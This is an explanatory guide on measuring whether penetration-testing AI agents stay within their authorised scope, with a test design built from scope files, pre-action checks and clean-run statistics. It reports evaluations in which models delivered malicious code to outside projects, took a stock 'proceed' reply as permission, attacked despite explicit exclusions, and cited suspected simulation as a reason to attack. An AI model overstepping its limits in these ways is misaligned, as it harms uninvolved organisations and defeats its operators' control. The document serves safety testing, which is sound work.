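In a different kind of exercise, UK AISI gave newer OpenAI models 100 simulated hacking challenges (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, September 2026). The instructions named a target and the networks in scope, and the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. Most runs began with a context summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers ran each challenge five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Other language models made up the tool outputs, so no action reached a real system. The researchers had switched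 off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer of the challenges, never did. Some runs reached their limit at an earlier stage of an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The researchers then took the ten challenges in which Astra had left the scope most often in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." This is equivalent to `default: refuse` in the scope file. The number of runs with an out-of-scope attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

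In July, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several excluded systems, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. That omission may have contributed to the incident.

Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of its runs on the ten challenges. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness sent a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of the runs.

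The main doubt about these results is that Astra might behave better on a real network. It often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason to attack. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and the instructions excluded those targets whether or not they were real.

A later report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gives results for eight models on the same kind of challenge:

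| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
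| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attacked, but it might if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

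Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident in simulation from an edited context summary. With 16 additions indicating that the target was a real outsider, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the attack was in scope. Asking an agent to explain the scope therefore doesn't test whether it will stay within it. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

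Results can also differ between kinds of work. OpenAI's safety document for Astra describes it as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but UK AISI found the opposite. Part of OpenAI's evidence comes from simulated coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 such tasks. Both findings could be right, so operators should test their agents on the kind of job they will do.

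### The test network

For the running example, the operator could build a private copy of the client's shop, login service, API and billing server, with invented data. One more server can stand in for an unrelated company. The copy should have no route to the internet, because the agents in both Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents reached real systems through an open route. Each server keeps its own log of the requests it receives.

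Some tasks should be dead ends, as in ScopeBench, where the agent should stop and list what it couldn't test. Others should have a permitted solution that takes longer than going through billing. The operator also plants flaws that GET requests can reveal in the shop, the login service and the API, so that there is useful work to measure.

### One control at a time

The operator starts with an ordinary written brief and adds one control in each version:

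| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A | A prose brief, with free-text handoffs |
| B | The scope file in the orchestrator's context |
| C | Required handoff fields, with exclusions that the harness copies from the file |
| D | Restatement after summaries, refusals and new hosts |
| E | A pre-action check that blocks violations |

Versions A and B must contain the same rules, including the default that everything unlisted is forbidden. If the file alone stated that default, it might do better because of the rule rather than the format. Descriptions of billing should match too, because in Kanchi's experiment agents interfered more often when they could read the payoff.

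The check should run in all five versions, but in versions A to D it only records its decision and lets the action through. Letting actions through is safe on a private copy, and it allows the operator to count attempts the same way in every version. In version E, a refusal may change what the agent does next, so it helps to compare the number of runs with any attempt as well as the total number of attempts.

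This order can't show what restatement would do without the handoff contract, or what the check would do alone. An extra version with only the prose brief and the check would answer the second question. If that version did as well as version E, the operator could save some effort, though the agents might waste time on requests that the check refuses.

### Session length and delegation depth

The operator can run each version with 100 and 1,000 actions, and with zero, one and two levels of subagents. Versions B and C are the same without subagents, which leaves 28 combinations. Running each combination 20 times takes 560 runs.

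The total number of actions should stay the same when the delegation depth changes. Otherwise a test with three subagents would allow three times as many chances for a mistake, and the operator might blame the handoffs for the extra mistakes. The tasks also need to be long enough, because a run that ends after 80 actions doesn't test whether the scope holds over 1,000.

Starting a test from a context summary, as UK AISI did, imitates a long session without running one in full. But the summary in its main test was part of a prepared scenario, and an agent's own summary might leave out different information. Souly and colleagues also found violations in challenges without summaries, although the rates aren't comparable. The operator should include some full-length runs and record the step at which each violation occurs. These runs are most important for testing whether restating the scope works,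 because the experiments on reminders used much shorter sessions.

According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated company network cost $168. At that price, the 280 long runs in this plan would cost about $47,000. An operator who only wants to know whether the finished system is acceptable can skip the comparison and test version E alone, at the greatest length and depth planned for the real job.

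### Three separate counts

The operator should keep these counts apart:

| Count | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted violations | The harness's log of proposals | A subagent proposes a request to billing |
| Executed violations | The log of the server that received the request | The request reaches billing |
| Completed work | Planted flaws that the agents report with evidence | Five of six flaws in the shop |

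The number of attempts includes the executed violations. If version E has many attempts but no executed violations, the check is working and the agents aren't following their instructions. If executed violations outnumber attempts, some traffic has bypassed the harness.

The harness can miss violations that its rule doesn't cover, such as the ticket reassignment in the helpdesk task, so a person should read some of the logs, including some from runs with no recorded violation.

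A scope test should count completed work separately from violations, because an agent that does nothing never breaks the scope. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho scored findings and harm separately for four models on two simulated systems. On a simulated water-treatment plant, Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 planted flaws, but the plant passed only 17% of its availability checks. Gemini Flash Lite found one flaw and caused no outage. On a business website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 flaws and exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats, while Gemini Flash Lite found no flaws and exposed no records. Each model ran only once on each system, so these results aren't enough to rank the models.

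The target hosts in Ho's study were fully in scope, so the outages and exposed records didn't come from attacking an excluded host. A client worried about outages and exposed records should also ask for counts of both.

The agents may never propose a request to billing, in which case the absence of executed violations is no evidence that the harness would have blocked one. A short script should send forbidden requests through every tool, including the command line, and from every level of delegation. It should also submit handoffs that omit the billing exclusion. The harness should refuse all of these requests and handoffs, and billing's log should stay empty. These checks take so little effort that the operator can repeat them after every change to the harness.

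### Small rates over many actions

The earlier example of an agent that respects the scope 99.9% of the time is one case of a general formula. If each of `n` independent actions has a chance `p` of violating the scope, the chance of at least one violation is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With a hypothetical `p` of 0.1%, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, for 100 actions. The table adds longer sessions and lower rates:

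| Chance per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An operator who wanted at most a 1% chance of a violation in 1,000 actions would need a violation rate of about one in 100,000 actions. The action count has to include every subagent's actions. If three subagents each take 1,000 actions at a violation rate of 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one violation is 95%.

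### Violations that come in clusters

In a real session, one dropped exclusion can affect every later action or every subagent, so violations tend to come together.

Suppose an operator finds 50 violations in 50 sessions of 1,000 actions each, an average rate of 0.1% per action. If the violations were independent, about 32 of the 50 sessions would contain at least one. But all 50 violations could have happened in a single session, 2% of the total. Fewer clients would then be affected, but one would receive 50 forbidden requests.

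In its July incident, UK AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, so an average over all 122 runs would describe neither model well.

Clustering also makes it risky to extrapolate from short tests. In ScopeBench, Opus 4.8 broke the scope in an estimated 30% of runs with up to 100 tool calls. Treating a session of 1,000 calls as ten such runs gives a 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, chance of at least one breach, but this assumes that real jobs hit dead ends as often as ScopeBench, which puts one in every run. A real job might have none in 1,000 calls, or dozens. The risk could also grow as the context fills up, which a short test wouldn't detect. The acceptance test therefore needs some sessions as long as the real ones.

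### What 100 clean runs allow

Even if 100 runs contain no violation, the true violation rate may still be well above zero. If the agents break the scope in 3% of runs, the chance that 100 independent runs are all clean is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The upper limit on the violation rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3% per run. At that rate, an operator with 20 similar jobs a year would have a 46% chance of at least one violation that year.

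A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs. A limit of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task usually aren't. If the operator ran 10 tasks 10 times each, and each task gave the same result every time, the 100 runs would contain only 10 separate observations, and the limit would be 26% instead of 3%. Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Caldwell and colleagues had 180 scoped runs for each model, from 30 tasks. After allowing for the repetition, they put Sonnet 4.6's adherence at 34.4%, with an interval from 21.7% to 47.8%. If all 180 runs had been independent, the interval would have been about 27% to 41%. The 180 runs gave only about as much information about adherence as 50 independent ones, so an operator with a fixed budget should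 add new tasks before repeating old ones.

Before the first run, the operator and the client should agree on what counts as a pass. For version E, they might require that the agent execute no violations in 300 full-length runs across at least 100 different tasks, and that it find at least 80% as many planted flaws as in version A. They might also limit the share of runs with an attempted violation, because if attempts are frequent, the client depends on the check alone.

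If a request reaches billing, the operator should find the cause, fix it and restart the count of clean runs from zero, because the earlier runs tested a system that still had the fault. The operator should also retest after changing the model or the harness version, even if the new model has nearly the same name as the old one. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%.
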